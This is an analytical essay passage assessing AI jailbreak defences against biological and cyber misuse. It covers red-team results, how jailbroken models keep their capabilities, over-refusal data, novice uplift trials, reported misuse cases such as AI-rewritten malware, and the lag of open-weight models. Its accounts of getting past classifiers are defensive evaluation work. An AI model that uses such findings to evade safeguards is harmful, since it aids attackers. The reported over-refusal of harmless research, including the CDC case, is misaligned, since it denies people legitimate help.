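Testers also disagree about what counts as an answer. Some count any reply that is not a refusal, while others require details that would help someone carry out a harmful plan. "Information about biological weapons" could therefore mean a paragraph from an encyclopedia or a working procedure. FAR.AI's checklist sets a higher standard, but the people who checked its graders were not experts in the weapons concerned. They could tell whether an answer was specific but not reliably whether it was correct, which matters because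 an attacker who follows a detailed but wrong procedure may lose months.

Results also depend on whether testers attack the model alone or the model with its safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of Astra before release. In one test, it asked for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without OpenAI's biology classifiers refused only 2.1% of these requests, while every version with full safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. This fix was still worthwhile because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

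How hard the defences are to break also depends on the subject. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It got a feasible attack plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Two of the plans involved a homemade bomb, and the other two involved an attack on the electrical grid with a drone or firearms. Developers have put most of their defensive effort into biology and computer attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models protect knowledge of pathogens.

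The most informative tests for a long project, such as making a pathogen, are those in which testers attack the full system and must find a reusable jailbreak that produces useful detail. One good plan may be enough for a bombing, so the Cisco and GAO tests come closer to measuring what that attacker needs, and their results are worrying.

### What a successful attacker gets

Many jailbreaks make the model do extra work, such as decoding a disguised request, which can make its answers worse. In an early test by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Under two jailbreaks, its score fell to 49% and 32%. An attacker who got past the filters might therefore have received answers only as good as those of a much weaker model.

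This loss has become much smaller. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Daniel Zhu and three colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. They used five multiple-choice tests of biology and other sciences, and kept the best result from ten wordings of each question, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of only 7.7% when it could reason at length. On four of the five tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few points of an Opus 4.5 that had not been jailbroken. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode disguised requests that confuse weaker ones.

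The loss in performance also depends on the task. Across all models, jailbreaks reduced scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, but by only 12.0% on a test that mainly requires recalling facts about biology. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on a longer task, the average loss was 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore be almost as good as the original at supplying a fact but still a good deal worse at carrying out a whole project. However, the agent experiment used only some of the jailbreaks, and the loss on such tasks may shrink in newer models, as it did on the easier tests.

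The averages include many jailbreaks that would fail against the real product. Most of the 28 rarely got past Anthropic's latest biology classifier, and some of those that often got past it reduced the model's ability by about a third. However, one jailbreak got past the classifier 84% of the time on two models and lowered their scores by only 10–14%. Automated attacks have also beaten the classifiers that guard some of the best-defended systems, as the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026.

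Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for the strongest models should not assume that jailbreaks make the models' answers worse. Clymer and colleagues' safety case already avoids this assumption, which now looks both cautious and realistic for a strong model.

### Harmless questions that defences block

A developer can make a model hard to jailbreak by blocking many requests, so a test of robustness means little without a test of over-refusal. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark covers both, with 542 questions written by biology experts. A public model should refuse the 249 questions about catastrophic harm and the 149 about legitimate research that someone could misuse, which SecureBio thinks only verified researchers should get help with. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects.

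*BioTIER* (2026) reports results for 52 models, whose refusal rates on hazardous questions varied by more than 90 percentage points. A handful refused nearly all of these questions, but most gave substantive answers to some. Most models answered the large majority of the harmless questions, and the researchers conclude that a developer can make a model refuse more hazardous questions without making it refuse more biology questions in general.

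Recent results show both kinds of error. The figures for Claude and Grok come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), and those for Beam from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model and date | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |
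| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Beam, November 2026 | 64.6% | 97.2% |

In BioTIER, Beam ranked second of 13 models at refusing hazardous questions but still answered more than a third of them. Opus 5.5 refused nearly all the hazardous questions, but in late October it also failed to answer most of the harmless ones. A week later, it answered many more harmless questions while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Many of the earlier blocks therefore did little for safety, at least against people who ask directly. The results do not show whether the looser filters are easier to jailbreak.

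Over-refusal can look tiny or severe depending on which questions a developer counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message in 1,000 concerns sensitive but harmless biology and the filters block 43% of these. The developer can report that it wrongly blocks only 0.043% of all traffic, but a virologist who asks such questions all day will find the product nearly useless. Over-refusal can also seriously harm the public. In 2026, Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Constantin. Trusted access could prevent such cases, but only if the researchers are approved before the outbreak starts.

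The changes in the table happened after the models were released, though their names stayed the same. SecureBio traces the changes to the companies' filters, not to the models' own refusals. It saw a similar change in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusals of hazardous questions rose from 46% to 74%. At first the model itself refused, but later a separate classifier blocked almost all of the refused questions, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. A published score can therefore become too high or too low within weeks.

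### How a longer test could settle the question

These tests don't show how long a defence would hold against a skilled group that kept attacking it for months. The 183 testers of Anthropic's prototype averaged about 16 hours each, and the 339 in the public challenge about 11. The only universal jailbreak that testers found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours, which suggests that many testers may have stopped too early.

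A better test would give several expert teams three months to attack each leading company's live product. The teams could use any method, including automated attacks that adapt to their target. They would open accounts as outsiders do, lose any that the company banned, and try to get answers to a few hundred varied requests. Subject experts would compare each answer with the unprotected model's. The company would repair its defences as usual, but the staff doing so would not know which accounts belonged to testers, because they might respond unusually fast if they did. Ten people working full-time for three months would put in about 5,000 hours, not much more than Anthropic's volunteers contributed in one week.

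The test should measure S, the average number of days a team needs to find a universal jailbreak, and L, the average number of days the jailbreak works before the company stops it. If the team starts looking for a new one only when the old one fails, then over a long period

**share of time with access = L / (S + L)**

A team that needs a week to find each jailbreak and can use it for one day before the company blocks it has access 12.5% of the time. If the company takes 30 days to block it, the share rises to 81%. A team that saved up several jailbreaks before using any could do better than the formula suggests, so the test has to last for months.

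If expert teams could get past the filters on only a few days in three months, novices could probably almost never do so, and developers could reasonably claim that jailbreaks are too slow and unreliable for a long weapons project. If the teams could get past them most of the time, filters would do little to stop organised groups, so developers would have to rely on identity checks and account review.

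## How much the withheld knowledge would help an attacker

A filter prevents little harm if the knowledge it withholds would not have helped the attacker much, even if no expert can break the filter. In the hypothetical project used earlier to explain evasion time, an unprotected model raised the share of successful attackers from 2% to 61%. Researchers have not measured a gain that large in a real laboratory, but they have measured large gains on written and computer-based biology tasks. Criminals and spies already use AI models in successful computer attacks.

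A simple ratio limits what defences can achieve. If an unprotected model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by k, defences that withheld all of its help would cut that chance by the fraction

**1 − 1/k**

With k = 2, perfect defences would prevent half the successful attacks, and with k = 5 they would prevent four in five. If k is 1 or less, they would prevent none. Like the uplift model, the ratio leaves out any effect AI has on the number of attempts or the damage.

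### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best laboratory evidence, a trial that Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran in the summer of 2025. The trial had 153 participants, whereas earlier hands-on trials had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short. No participant had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

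The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. These were mid-2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but got no written procedures and had nobody to ask for help.

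Five tasks together imitated reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling two rings of DNA (plasmids) from fragments, and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
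| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The main result, for the three core tasks, shows no benefit from AI. But there were only nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

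They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the central estimate, perfect defences would prevent about 30% of successes on such a task. At the upper end of the interval they would prevent 62%, and at the lower end none.

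People with AI models also got further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 steps. Eight weeks may have been too short for this progress to produce finished viruses. Real attackers could take longer, or ask a friend with laboratory experience. But they would have to find a laboratory and buy the materials, both of which Active Site provided, and combine the separate tasks into one project.

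In November 2026, SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND published a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about what a novice could do with Claude Fable 5.2 if its filters failed.

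### Expert scores on virology tests

The same mid-2025 models had already outscored most experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of practical troubleshooting in virology experiments. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The people in Active Site's AI group could consult o3 every day, but 73 of the 77 did not finish the core tasks.

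Novices do much better with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several AI models, again from mid-2025. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had done four of the eight sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. This comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

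Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some novices evidently overruled good answers or asked poor questions. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Those safeguards were weaker than the ones on the best-defended models of late 2026.

A high test score may not lead to success in a laboratory. The test question already contains the observations an expert would consider relevant, in the right terms. A beginner has to notice that cells look wrong, describe them accurately, and recognise when the model's reply doesn't make sense. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a pipette or keep a sample sterile.

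This practical ability is the tacit knowledge that experts disagree about when they estimate time-cost curves. An attacker also faces obstacles unrelated to skill, such as getting equipment and ingredients that suppliers may refuse to sell, and keeping a long project going in secret. A model can suggest ways around these problems, but a troubleshooting test doesn't measure how well it does so.

Nobody yet knows how to convert a test score into an expected success rate. A group at the University of Virginia has received $3.4 million to study how scores on AI tests relate to real laboratory ability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). Until someone establishes that relationship, a developer that relies on test scores has to guess the success rate, which is the most important number in its safety case.

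### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have tried to estimate the final risk directly. The most recent such survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's trial. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists' median forecast for the AI group was 40%, the furthest from the actual result.

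The same people estimated the chance that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again after learning the results. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. In that case, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A five-fold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the forecast risk, presumably because an attacker also has to succeed at other steps.

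An earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the defences themselves. The respondents estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
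|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected closed models and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The two measures in the last row would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI, or 0.85 of 0.95 percentage points. This is approximate because it subtracts one median from another. The first measure combined jailbreak protection with a requirement that the most advanced models be closed. The second required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences.

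The 0.4% figure assumes both jailbreak protection and screening, so it cannot show how much jailbreak protection would achieve alone. If the two worked independently and equally well, each alone would remove about two thirds of the added risk, but the total would be the same if jailbreak protection removed half and screening removed almost four fifths of the rest. The forecast also assumes that attackers cannot download an equally capable open-weight model. It is therefore evidence for the policies combined, and a company that only improves its own filters should not expect the same result.

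AI had already met the condition for the 1.5% estimate by the time the study appeared. Most participants had expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but o3 already did when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. Taken literally, the estimate implies that the median expert should then have put the risk at 1.5%. Yet the people Parry and colleagues surveyed later still gave a median of 0.3%. They were a different group and answered a slightly different question, so the lower figure may not mean that experts changed their minds. But it suggests that people find a test score more alarming as a distant prospect than after a model has achieved it and no epidemic has followed.

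The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The forecasts are useful for working out which findings would change informed people's minds, but they are too uncertain for a developer to judge from them whether its filters will prevent ten expected deaths a year or a thousand.

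### Misuse that developers have found

Records of real misuse avoid some of the guesswork because they concern people who were trying to achieve something. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes what users tried to do with Claude and, in many cases, what they achieved before the company stopped them.

| What the users attempted | What the defences did | What had already succeeded |
|---|---|---|
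| Espionage by a suspected Russian state group | Anthropic intervened after the thefts | Theft of emails from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Break-ins by a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Anthropic banned the accounts after the break-ins | Access to an education company and a retailer, and over a dozen possible new software flaws in a month |
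| Attacks on European political organisations by one French-speaking activist | Anthropic intervened after the thefts | Break-ins at several sites and theft of about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |
| Bird flu research by a scientist in a region Anthropic does not serve | Filters confined the work to two weak models | Weeks of help with study design and data analysis |
| A grant application for research on poxviruses | Filters allowed it | A complete draft from Claude Opus 5 in about an hour |

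The computer attacks are the clearest evidence that withheld abilities would help attackers. The activist used Claude to develop and debug a way of exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The suspected Russian group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Microsoft had published its own account of one of this group's methods in July, so the evidence does not come from Anthropic alone.

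It is harder to say how much of this harm the attackers would have caused anyway. The Russian intelligence service had skilled hackers before it used Claude, and criminals were stealing customer databases long before 2025. Anthropic's view that such campaigns no longer need skilled teams seems plausible for the activist, who worked alone, but there are no similar activists without AI to compare with. The attackers also used Anthropic's less heavily defended models, so their success shows that the help was valuable, but it doesn't show that the strongest defences would have failed.

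The scientists in the biology cases may have meant no harm, but the bird flu project shows how a filter can reduce uplift without stopping the user. The scientist exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the filters on stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The filters hardly intervened in the two toxin cases, which concerned new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to cover this research.

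Anthropic also says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it can no longer say this of its current models. This matters because both trials with novices leave out trained scientists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from a model's ideas.

### Misuse that nobody sees

A provider can report only the misuse it detects, so its records may be a misleading sample. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated how worrying each account's use of AI was. The share rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

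This could mean that attackers were getting more dangerous help, or that Anthropic was getting better at finding higher-risk attackers. As an invented example, suppose there were 600 lower-risk and 600 higher-risk attackers in each half of the year, and Anthropic always caught 40% of the lower-risk ones (240). If it caught 20% of the higher-risk attackers (120) in the first half, they would make up 33% of the accounts it banned. If it caught 51% of them (306) in the second half, their share would rise to 56%, even though the attackers had not changed.

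Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but argue that the attackers' behaviour also changed, since more of them were asking for help inside networks they had already entered. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably left out people who asked for little or hid their purpose well. The sample also cannot include attackers who got past the defence unnoticed, and they matter most for judging it.

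Blocked requests are hard to interpret for a different reason. A refusal shows that someone asked for something the filter classifies as dangerous, but not that the person could have used the answer. A student curious about nerve agents and a competent chemist planning to make one may each add one to the count of blocked requests.

For computer attacks, investigators could take a random sample of break-ins and look for signs of AI in each, so the result would not depend on which accounts a provider had noticed. This would still miss attacks where AI left no trace. Biological attacks are far too rare for such a sample, so most of the evidence has to come from controlled trials.

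### Whether practical skill is the bottleneck

On one reading of this evidence, jailbreak defences for biology protect little at present, because novices lack the practical skill to succeed even with a model's answers. Models that outscored virologists did not help novices complete the work. Participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

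On the other reading, the novices of 2025 lacked correct advice, which newer models can supply. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues and the pattern of results in the original trial both support this. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually need a mentor to teach them sterile technique and what healthy cells look like. Yet more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. Far fewer assembled the plasmids, which required them to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments, and the models often gave wrong answers about this. Bad information seems to have been a large part of the difficulty, at least for that task.

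*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and co-authors, 2026) goes further. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, it argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so lack of experience is a weak protection. But if that is right and novices can learn those skills from videos, some attackers could succeed without a model, and a model would add less to their chances. Jailbreak defences are most valuable if the practical work is fairly easy but the knowledge needed to plan it is hard to get elsewhere.

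Automation could also reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. The user needs less expertise, but people had to build the laboratory, and they still prepare its ingredients and deal with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner notes that the published study does not show that novices could do dangerous work this way. An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, and its owner could refuse the request.

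The second reading now has somewhat better support, because the newer models have corrected some of the errors that held novices back. But nobody has shown that better advice leads to more finished viruses. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

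None of this applies to most computer attacks, where the model can do the practical work itself. The people in Anthropic's cases did not have to learn a physical skill before they could use what Claude produced. It is clear enough that the withheld ability would help with those attacks, so the argument is mainly about whether attackers can get it elsewhere.

### A trial that could decide

A new laboratory trial could test both readings by varying the participants' skill as well as their access to AI. It would use the same tasks and harmless virus as Active Site, but with four groups. Two would be untrained novices, and two would be people who had completed a practical laboratory course. In each pair, one group would have only the internet and the other would also have the strongest available model without its defences.

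If practical skill is the bottleneck, the model should help the trained people much more than the novices. If bad advice was the bottleneck in 2025, a model that gives good advice should help the novices too. If neither group gains much, even perfect filters would do little to reduce the risk from people at these skill levels.

The trial would need enough participants to give a clear answer. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, about 65 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. Detecting a rise to 10% with the same probability would take about 580 in each group. A trial with 260 people could therefore detect the five-fold gain that would substantially change the forecasters' views, but easily miss a doubling. The participants should also have six months instead of eight weeks, so that those who make faster progress have time to finish. They should have to choose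 their materials from real suppliers' catalogues, with the organisers checking each order before it goes out.

A fifth group, of novices, could use the same model with its defences on. The developer would extend its filters to cover the harmless virus, and participants could try any jailbreak they found. The difference in success between this group and the novices with the unprotected model would directly measure how much success the defences prevent. Separate tests of jailbreaks and uplift can only estimate this.

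Active Site's last session was in August 2025, and by the time the results appeared six months later, better models were already on sale. If researchers repeated the trial each year with the same tasks, they could see whether the gain from AI was growing, and developers could adjust how much they block before an attack revealed the change.

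## Whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere

An attacker who can choose among several models will use the one that is cheapest to jailbreak and good enough for the task. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and would cost more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5, if one exists. If the two models were equally useful, making Fable 5 even harder to jailbreak would not raise an attacker's costs. FAR.AI cautions that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its own tools, not what one would sell for.

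### When the better-defended model is more capable

The result changes if the model that is harder to break is also more useful. The earlier example of displacement gave an attacker a 5% chance of success without AI, 12% with a weaker model and 20% with a stronger one. Let V be the amount that certain success would be worth to the attacker, p the chance of success with a given model, and c the cost of breaking that model. A calculating attacker chooses the model with the highest value of

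**p × V − c**

If the weaker model costs $58 to break, the attacker will pay up to $58 + (0.20 − 0.12) × V to break the stronger one. Above that price, the attacker switches to the weaker model. The table gives this limit for three attackers and shows how it falls if the weaker model improves enough to give an 18% chance.

| Value of success to the attacker | Most they would pay if the weaker model gives 12% | Most they would pay if it gives 18% |
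|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $858 | $258 |
| $100,000 | $8,058 | $2,058 |
| $1 million | $80,058 | $20,058 |

Suppose the stronger model costs $14,000 to break. If the weaker model gives a 12% chance of success, the first two attackers have already switched to it, so hardening the stronger model further has no effect on them. The third will stay with the stronger model until breaking it costs more than $80,058, and switching will then lower that attacker's chance of success from 20% to 12%. Once the weaker model is just as good, all three will switch to it and pay only $58.

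Few real attackers calculate like this, and someone with $5,000 cannot spend $14,000 however much they want to succeed. Some tasks are also all or nothing, so a small difference in ability can matter a great deal. A model that can do most of the work of breaking into a computer may be useless to a person who can't do the rest. The benefit of protecting the strongest model against jailbreaks still depends on the best model that attackers can get cheaply, which is often an open-weight model because its developer cannot filter requests or ban anyone.

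### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI measured in two ways how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at computer attack. It first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code. The easiest needed only a technical background, and the hardest usually needed someone with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

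AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

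The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would not help much if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also could not tell from its results how soon such models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose advances were among the largest AISI had seen.

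UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, a newer model released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, did worse than the best models on two hacking tests. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The other test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web page code in Chrome. The best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

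Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, passed that threshold in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview can. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, on flaws in the same Chrome software, GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

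Testers other than Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, have also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Using GLM-5.3 for such an attack might therefore cost less than jailbreaking Fable 5.

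The lag for this ability was about four months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3 in August. But Mythos Preview was never on general sale, and the public could not buy a model of its class until Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. Attackers who wanted to build complete exploits therefore had to get past Fable 5's filters for less than three months before they could download a model with much the same ability.

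### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates of the lag range from about two months to seven. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in a finding from October 2025 and four months in one from May 2026.

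The most recent estimate is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares older and newer models on one index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight model with the highest score was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

| Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Short computer security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
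| Long attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Building complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Computer security, by Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

One reason for the differences is that the counts stop on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 100 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise from 64 to 164 days and then drop back, averaging 114. Estimates made at different points in that cycle could range from about two months to five and all be correct.

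Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that developers may have reached the same score earlier with private models. Counting from public release suits the study of jailbreaks, because outsiders can't jailbreak a model until they have access to it. But defenders who get early access, as some did with Mythos Preview, have longer to prepare than Raschka's figure suggests.

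Open-weight models also tend to be further behind closed models on long tasks than on short ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, suggests that open-weight models can score well on tests but sometimes generalise less well than closed models. An open-weight model may therefore be nearly as good for an attacker who wants help with one piece of code, but a closed model may be better for one who wants AI to run an entire attack.

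A lag in months is also a poor measure of how different the models are. When progress is fast, a model four months behind may lack an ability that the best closed models have, as Kimi K3 did in July. The same lag may make hardly any difference when progress is slow.

Which country a model comes from matters less to attackers than to governments. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December. If the United States had banned American companies from releasing open-weight models, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher.

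Finally, the largest open-weight models don't run on an ordinary computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on specialised data-centre chips. An attacker can rent such chips or pay a company that hosts the model, but both leave a customer record, and a host could add its own filters. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer hardware match the best closed models within a year or less. An attacker who wants to run the model at home may therefore have to wait longer than the table suggests.

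### What GLM-5.2 refuses, and the lag in biology

A model keeps its refusal training when its weights are published, so an attacker may still have to get past it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI asked the model for help with 30 computer attacks, making the harmful purpose obvious each time. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten technical tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws, without saying why, it never refused.

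A malicious user has good reason to leave out the purpose, so these refusals mostly stop careless people. A model that judges requests by their stated aim is also unlikely to catch the attackers described earlier, who split a project into harmless-looking parts. CAISI adds that its results show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. Someone who runs the model privately can also remove its refusals, so the real barrier to misuse is lower than those results suggest. Vonk estimates that this costs about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. Many attackers would not need to spend that, since Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

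GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how good the help is.

The closest thing to a measured lag in biology comes from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and computer security tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the computer security ones that SaferAI could not finish testing it. The estimate of a few months covers both subjects and is much less precise than AISI's estimate for computer attacks.

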